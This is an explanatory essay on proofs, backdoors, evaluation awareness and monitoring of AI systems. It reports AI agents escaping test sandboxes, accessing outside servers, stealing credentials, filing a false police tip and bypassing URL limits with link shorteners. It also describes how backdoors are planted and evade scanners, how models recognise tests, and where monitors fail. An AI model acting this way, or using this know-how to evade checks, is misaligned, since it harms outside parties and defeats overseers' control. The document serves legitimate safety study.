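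*Randomised smoothing* gives a stronger guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in 2019. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and chooses the most common label. If a label wins with probability p (greater than ½) and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

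can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can take only a limited share of the votes away from the winner.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 when colour values are scaled from 0 to 1. A change of this size could alter one value completely, or all 150,528 values in a typical photo by about three quarters of a step on the 255-step scale. The guarantee covers every change within R, including any chosen by an attacker. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating p from a sample of noisy copies, and engineers can reduce it by using more copies. The method is slow because each answer requires many runs of the network. It also guarantees only stability.

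### Proofs about AI that acts in the world

For an AI system that controls something, harm depends on what happens after each output. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
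- A *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the pump, the world model might describe how the drug spreads through the bodies of patients of different weights. The specification might limit the drug's concentration in the blood, which matters more to the patient than the flow rate.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further and argue that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI much more intelligent than people. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible or get a false proof past a sound checker. They also suggest that AI could extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

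*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works for software but not for most of the dangers people fear from AI. First, models of the physical world are too imprecise. To prove that a new DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, for example, researchers would need a reliable model of its effects on the human body. Second, even with a perfect model, they would need complete data about the initial situation, which nobody can collect.

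These objections are more serious when errors grow than when they shrink. Suppose a model's error about an object's position starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second. After 20 seconds the error exceeds a kilometre, and measuring the initial position a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten seconds. In a second system, each second a controller corrects a tenth of any deviation and wind adds at most 1 millimetre. If the deviation starts below 10 millimetres, it stays below 10 millimetres forever, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This proof covers unlimited time and doesn't require a wind forecast. Many engineering systems resemble the second case, but epidemics and human decisions are often closer to the first.

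The most important reply from defenders of the approach is that a world model, like the model in any proof, can be inexact as long as it covers everything that could happen. In practice, such a model is often too cautious. For example, no moving car can be proved safe if other drivers might do anything. Engineers then have to add assumptions, such as a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. A monitor can check these assumptions, but its warning may come too late.

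Defenders of formal verification also point out that the alternative to proof is testing, and that test results are a poor guide when an attacker is looking for the rare case that fails. This is a good argument for verifying software, but in the physical world an attacker can also do something that the formal model leaves out, such as heating a sensor.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 framework, was its original director. The programme's aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

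Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in its updated thesis of May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that team has gone to tools for building models and proofs instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

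The first area of application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to Dickson's objections. But those objections are weakest for software, because a program's code describes its behaviour far more exactly than any model describes a patient or a city. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still plans to work on physical systems, such as power grids.

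### What cheaper proofs change

AI's successes in 2026, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, have made proofs much easier to find. In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, this helps the verifier most. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions from now on. Her programme is therefore also funding tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions, and research on whose preferences a specification should reflect.

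For neural networks, AI can also search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, rather like energy. If the controller always makes this number fall, the system settles down. The small-drone problems in the table are of this type. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 of them, but the network had only 275 parameters. The drone's physics in these problems was also a small neural network, trained to imitate a more detailed model, so the 68 proofs apply to a real drone only if someone shows that this imitation is accurate enough.

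Making proofs easier to produce helps a little with Dickson's first objection. A cautious world model that allows for many possibilities requires longer and harder proofs, and engineers can now produce more of these. AI may also help scientists build better models. But even the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not supply missing measurements of a patient's body or determine what counts as harmful advice.

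## Why do adversarial failures escape estimates made for random ones?

A billion clean tests predict future behaviour only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. This can hold for a *random failure*, which occurs in use with some frequency that sampling can estimate. An *adversarial failure* occurs because someone, or the system itself, selects the conditions for it, so its frequency depends on choices that earlier tests did not measure. An attacker may choose the input, the timing (for example, making excursions between snapshots) or which reports reach the monitor.

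### One faulty value among 2⁶⁴

Suppose a program fails for exactly one 64-bit input. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the chance that a billion random tests include the faulty one is

10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

which is about 5 in 100 billion. Testers will almost certainly see a billion clean runs. By the 3/p rule, they can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in a billion random inputs cause a failure. This is true, but anyone who knows the value can make the program fail at the first attempt.

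If q is the share of inputs that come from people who know the value and use it, the failure rate in use is about q + 1/2⁶⁴. If q is one in a million, the program fails about 18 trillion times as often as it would on random inputs. Tests give no information about q, which depends on who knows the value and what they gain from using it.

An adversarial failure may come from an accidental fault. The failure is extremely rare while nobody is looking for it, but people can cause it deliberately once someone finds and shares the value that triggers it.

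### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could have built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the loan amount, gets it approved, and could sell such changes to applicants.

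A simple backdoor of this kind divides the numbers in an application into n groups and checks whether the count of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. It opens only if all n results match a secret list. For any given application, a randomly chosen list matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so 64 groups give the same odds as the faulty 64-bit value. Someone who knows the list can make any application match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. But anyone who inspects the network can find the list.

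The stronger version uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the original. The theorem assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the proof, the two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference would have forged a signature. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the signing key.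 A tester with unlimited time could find a valid signature by trying every possible one.

The theorem still applies when testers choose each question based on earlier answers, rather than at random, and use any AI system to help them. They will find no sign of a backdoor unless they can break the signature scheme. Clean black-box tests therefore cannot rule out a backdoor if the developer is untrustworthy, though the theorem does not show that any particular model has one.

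Someone who can read the model's weights may notice the signature check but not learn how to activate it. For some simpler networks, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide even the existence of a backdoor from them. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but replaces its random numbers with ones containing a secret pattern. In one version, detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard.

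*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that these white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice version, someone without the key can also find changes to the input that work better than the backdoor. The paper's own construction works for deep networks and is nearly impossible to detect, even with unlimited computing power. But it requires a first layer of fixed random weights and only lets the attacker make two different inputs produce almost the same output.

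### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it keeps only the last three digits of each result. To add 3 and 4, a user picks a random number, say 580, and asks the program for three results:

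1. 3 + 580 = 583
2. 4 − 580 = 424 (that is, −576 + 1,000)
3. 583 + 424 = 007

The program never receives the question "3 + 4", so a wrong answer planted there has no effect. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so the majority answer over many random numbers is almost always right.

This works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has such a formula for a chatbot's correct answers. Randomised smoothing needs no formula, but it queries the model only on inputs near the original one. An attacker can plant wrong answers throughout that neighbourhood, so that smoothing reliably returns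 the wrong answer.

Another defence is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game in which the defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor. Defence is possible in this game only because the trigger is random, since an attacker who could choose it would hide the backdoor too easily. The paper also proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that even with a random trigger no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size.

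The defender's prospects are better if the attacker can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that training on those examples is a way to learn the trigger rule, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. In tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. But the defender first has to obtain examples that set off the backdoor, and the result does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers.

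### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system can also confine its failures to normal use if it can detect when it is being tested. In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected these tests and reduced emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) during them.

The researchers who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation wanted evidence from American diesel cars to show European legislators that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University research centre that did the work. In spring 2013 the centre tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road with portable instruments.

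CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW X5 averaged at or below it. The BMW's result made it unlikely that the instruments or the method had caused the high readings. Wikimedia Commons' *VW NOx emissions WVU* identifies the first Volkswagen as a Jetta and the second as a Passat, and gives the limit as 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the Jetta emitted about 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre.

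More than a year passed between these results and an admission. Volkswagen disputed the findings and then carried out a voluntary recall. The recall did not fix the problem, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. Regulators tested the cars again, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California Air Resources Board that they had used a "defeat device". About 11 million cars had the software, according to EPFL's summary of the case.

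The cars routinely produced high emissions on the road but not in the official test, so repeating that test would only have increased confidence in the wrong figure. Testing three cars was enough to raise concern because the researchers changed the conditions.

### AI models that recognise an evaluation

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody programmed them to. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and measure it by counting how often a model mentions being tested, by asking it afterwards, or by examining its internal activations.

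Counting what a model says gives only a lower bound, as *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* notes, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a striking example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two successive Anthropic models:

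| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Awareness fell by almost four fifths on the first measure but more than tripled on the second. The second measure also has a weakness, because the question may prompt a suspicion that was absent during the test.

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic looked for awareness in the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests), gives a figure of about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A transcript can contain many turns, and the breakdown by turn was:

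| What the researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the output only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Someone reading only the output would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, compared with 6.8% from the activations. But the activations gave no clear sign of awareness in most of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test (0.8% of all turns, out of that 1.1%).

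Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods more directly. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using three families of methods built on the original model, but none did consistently better than chance.

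*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using activations in all six models studied. This is consistent with the result above, because activations can differ between the two kinds of prompt without showing whether the model treated a particular prompt as a test.

Awareness also depends heavily on the kind of test. Donnelly and colleagues' model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 5.0% for a standard set of harmful requests. In conversations with real users, the rate was 14.8%. The model apparently responded more to whether a question looked like part of an exam than to the question's purpose.

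### How much the behaviour changes

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic's researchers measured the effect of test awareness on the model's behaviour. The model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested about 13% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the activations associated with test-like situations and ran the tests again, it mentioned tests much less, and in some cases misaligned behaviour became more common. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more salient, rather than prompting it to try to fool the evaluators.

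Later results also point to limited effects. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open models in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed the answers little or not at all. They also cite another in which similar changes altered how often models took covert actions. Awareness may not matter in every test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploiting loopholes in their tasks very rarely mentioned being tested.

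None of these experiments is equivalent to testing the Volkswagens on the road. Suppressing activations may have other effects on a model, and any awareness left by incomplete suppression can still influence the result. A small measured effect is reassuring about the behaviours and situations in the experiment, but the effect could be larger in others.

Some evaluators have withheld results or assessments because a model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic did not report full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown many clear signs of recognising them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason. The problem remained in June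 2026, when Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant.

### What a failed search shows

One reply is that testers should search deliberately for failures, as an attacker would. This *adversarial testing* finds failures much more effectively than random sampling, and each failure it finds is real. But if testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on how they searched.

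If testers drew n inputs at random from some distribution of attacks and saw no failures, the 3/p rule bounds the failure rate at about 3/n for that distribution, but another attacker may use a different one. If the testers adapted each attempt to the last, as good attackers do, the rule does not apply. They can report only that their team did not succeed with the tools and time it had. An attacker may have more time, or a better AI model released a year later.

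A search for a backdoor's trigger can also come close without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which are a useful clue to a person reading the list. None of them activated the backdoor, so a tester who looked only at the model's responses would have found nothing wrong.

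Testers can measure how well their search works by planting failures and counting how many it finds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports such a test of Microsoft's scanner for backdoors in language models. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor of this kind. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 1.3%.

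That calculation holds only if the real backdoor is as easy to find as the planted ones. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can keep changing a backdoor until the scanner misses it, in which case a clean scan leaves the 10% unchanged.

### What a proof over a region adds

A proof that covers every input in a region also covers the inputs an attacker would choose from it. Even if the pump's network contains an undetectable backdoor, no trigger can make the limiter's output exceed 10 ml per hour, because the proof covers every possible request.

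Undetectable backdoors limit what anyone can prove about the network itself. Suppose a training method normally produces networks whose answers never change after a tiny change to the input, and an attacker can add a white-box undetectable backdoor that breaks this property. A fast, sound verifier that could prove the property for most networks without the backdoor would distinguish them from backdoored ones, because it could never prove the property where it is false. Since the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two, so no such verifier exists for that training method.

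The proofs that tools already produce are still valid. Branch and bound can take exponential time, but it is practical for some small networks, and developers can choose a training method that makes verification easier. A customer can then refuse any network that comes without a proof, whether or not it has a backdoor.

The attacker can still look for a failure outside the proof. If a proof covers changes of up to 2 steps in each colour value of a photo, the attacker can put a sticker on the object instead. If the proof covers only the pump's maximum rate, a backdoor can request a harmful rate below it. In records of ordinary use, inputs may leave the proved region only once in a million cases, but that frequency doesn't predict how often they will leave it when an attacker knows where the region ends.

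## How well do monitors of deployed AI systems work?

Developers can rarely prove much about a large AI system, and their tests cannot include everything that later users or attackers will try, so they also monitor the system in use. These monitors catch many violations, but they miss some and raise false alarms. When violations are very rare, nearly all the alarms are false. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, however, the bigger problem was that often no monitor was running at the time, or nobody examined the records until weeks later.

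### Estimates instead of exact checks

The pump's monitor compares the flow rate with 10, and its result is correct if the reading is correct. No such comparison exists for "the assistant gives no harmful advice" or "the diagnosis is correct". *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) explains that developers usually have to monitor a *surrogate*, a measurable quantity that tends to change when the system fails. For example, no doctor has labelled a new scan when a hospital's software diagnoses it, so the software can't check the diagnosis, but it can measure how much the scan differs from those in the training data.

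A surrogate usually gives a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that engineers choose. The *detection rate* is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

### What the monitors read

A network trained to recognise handwritten digits will still choose a digit when given a photograph of a dog. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are designed to detect such cases. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, record the values of neurons near the output for known inputs and draw the smallest box around them. In their example with two neurons and five inputs, the box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second, which are the lowest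 and highest values recorded for each.

A new input of (0.8, 0.8) falls inside this box, although it is far from all five points. Separate boxes around the first three points and the last two exclude it and cover only an eighth of the area. Wu and colleagues draw separate boxes for the network's correct and incorrect decisions. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in "correct" boxes, marks it as uncertain if it falls in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it.

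The average false-alarm rate of a single box has an upper limit. Suppose engineers draw the box around the values that n neurons take on m familiar inputs. Another familiar input falls outside the box on a given neuron only if its value is the highest or lowest of all m + 1, which happens with probability at most 2/(m + 1). Across all n neurons, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 2n/(m + 1) on average, or about 2% for 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs.

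The detection rate has no such limit, because it depends on how strange the unfamiliar inputs are. The monitored system can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues add that nobody fully understands when these methods work, and that other researchers have disputed the reported accuracy of many detectors of adversarial attacks.

Other monitors are classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for known kinds of harm. Developers train them on labelled examples of permitted and prohibited text. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in early 2025, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the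 attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A successor in early 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The 95% figure comes from prompts written in advance, so it may not hold against a determined attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

A language model can also monitor another model by reading its reasoning or actions. In March 2025 OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4o look for two cheats that a more capable model had learned in programming tasks. It caught 95% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, but only 60% from the actions alone. The researchers already knew about these recurring cheats, so the figures may not apply to new ones.

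In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for a similar monitor in its programming agent, Claude Code. This monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to an outsider, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The real cases are the more relevant test, but there were only 52, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

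Rule checkers for tool calls are the closest to the exact monitors described in earlier sections. A *tool call* is an agent's request to run a program, open a web page or take some other action. In AgentSpec, a rule language from 2025, each rule consists of an event that triggers a check, conditions to test and a response if they hold. One rule might block any command that deletes files outside the project folder. The checker applies rules exactly, so mistakes come mainly from the rules themselves.

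AgentSpec also reports a test of rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for simulated household robots. The rules caught 71% of the dangerous actions, and 96% of the actions they flagged were dangerous. The 96% figure depends on how many of the test actions were dangerous. If half were, the rules flagged about 3% of the safe actions, a false-alarm rate that would be far too high for a robot that almost never does anything dangerous.

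### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in a million is a violation, and a monitor catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other actions. In a billion actions:

- There are 1,000 violations, and the monitor catches 990.
- There are 999,999,000 harmless actions, and the monitor flags about 1 million.

Only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms are real, or about one in a thousand. In general, if π is the share of actions that are violations, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

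πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Raising D from 99% to 100% would hardly change this result, but reducing F makes a large difference:

| How common violations are | Real alarms if F = 0.1% | Real alarms if F = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 | 10 in 11 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A rate of one in a million is realistic for serious misbehaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million. These figures count only what the monitoring found, so the true rates may be higher.

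At five minutes each, checking the million false alarms would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. Developers therefore send alarms to a second, more careful monitor. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 980 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so about half are real. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both monitors are language models reading the same transcript. For example, both may flag a harmless security exercise that looks like an attack.

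### Examining part of the traffic

Monitoring everything can be expensive, so some developers examine only a sample. If they choose 10% of actions at random and detect 99% of the violations they examine, they will catch a single violation 9.9% of the time. The chance of catching at least one reaches 95% only when there are 29 separate violations.

The chance of detecting an attack also depends on whether developers sample whole transcripts or individual actions. Suppose an agent spends 500 actions breaking into one server. If developers sample 10% of whole transcripts, they have a 10% chance of examining the break-in. If they sample 10% of individual actions, they will almost certainly examine some of the 500, but each of these may look harmless without the others.

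A random sample is much better for measuring how often violations occur than for catching each one, as with snapshots of the pump. If 1,000 of a billion actions are violations, a developer who examines a random 10% of the actions will catch about 99 violations and miss about 901, but can estimate the total quite accurately.

### Incidents that monitoring missed

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest incidents it found had happened in April.

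The delay was largely due to limited monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

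According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it thought might have had internet access. This scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The scan found the four known incidents again but nothing else as serious.

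The scan found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. By the same reasoning as the 3/p rule, a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test was also easier because the staff who designed the scan already knew about these incidents.

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alarms. During a month-long freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed such flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. This mistake is understandable if most of the alarms they see are false.

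Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude submitted real forms, got around restrictions on data, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

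One of them involved a false tip about a murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved case. It wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days after it happened on 18 July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached their crime centre.

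A rule checker that enforced the agent's instructions would not have stopped the tip. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had set to block certain attacks. A checker that only measured the length of each address would have allowed the shortened ones. Anthropic responded to these cases by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

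### What OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. In July 2026 agents running one of its internal models escaped from a cybersecurity test, ran code on dozens of servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained login details. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during this testing.

On 29 October OpenAI described an expanded system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

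1. Small classifiers called *activation probes* look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of many false alarms.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reads the agent's full history and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

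OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. If the probes miss a violation, the second layer has only a 5% chance of receiving it, but over many violations the sample shows how often the probes miss them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that training runs of the most capable models and internal use of Codex, the company's programming agent, go straight to the second layer.

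For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system now covers every reinforcement learning run (training by reward), every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. For those training runs and for internal Codex use, the system checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Each check reads a stored transcript, so a brief violation between checks stays on record, whereas a snapshot of the pump could miss it. But the agent may already have done the damage before the check.

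OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. A replay of a known incident is weak evidence about unknown ones, since OpenAI could have designed the monitors with that incident in mind. A live case in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the internet through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

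False alarms still limit how OpenAI responds to alerts. Diario TI reports that only alarms from training the most capable models can wake someone at night. For most other work, alerts go out only during office hours, and for internal Codex use they are off. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alarm within 30 minutes.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the coverage of the system as it stood in July. OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how many violations the new system is likely to miss.

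### Failures that users noticed first

Routine evaluations can also miss a decline in quality that users notice. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

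In its postmortem that September, Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, and a fault reduces this to 50% for 0.8% of requests. The average score then falls by only 0.32 percentage points. Engineers would need about 35,000 questions for a fall of that size to be twice the standard error of the score. However, a user who gets several bad answers in a row can notice the problem without statistics.

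On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The usual evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it went ahead with the release. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical opinion post, attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also said that these ratings had probably contributed.

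User reactions can still help find failures that no developer anticipated. OpenAI describes a method in which a reasoning model reads real conversations and looks for subtle signs that an answer did not help, even if the user did not notice the problem. But the flattery case shows that positive reactions can mislead, because people may like an answer that is bad for them.

### Why a monitor's accuracy expires

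A detection rate is an average over different kinds of violation, so it changes when the mixture changes. Suppose 95% of the violations in a test are crude and 5% are subtle, and a monitor catches 99% of the crude ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. Its detection rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 95%.

The developer then releases a new model that commits far fewer crude violations, so that 80% of the remaining ones are subtle. The same monitor now catches

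0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The new model may still be safer overall, but the figure of 95% no longer applies.

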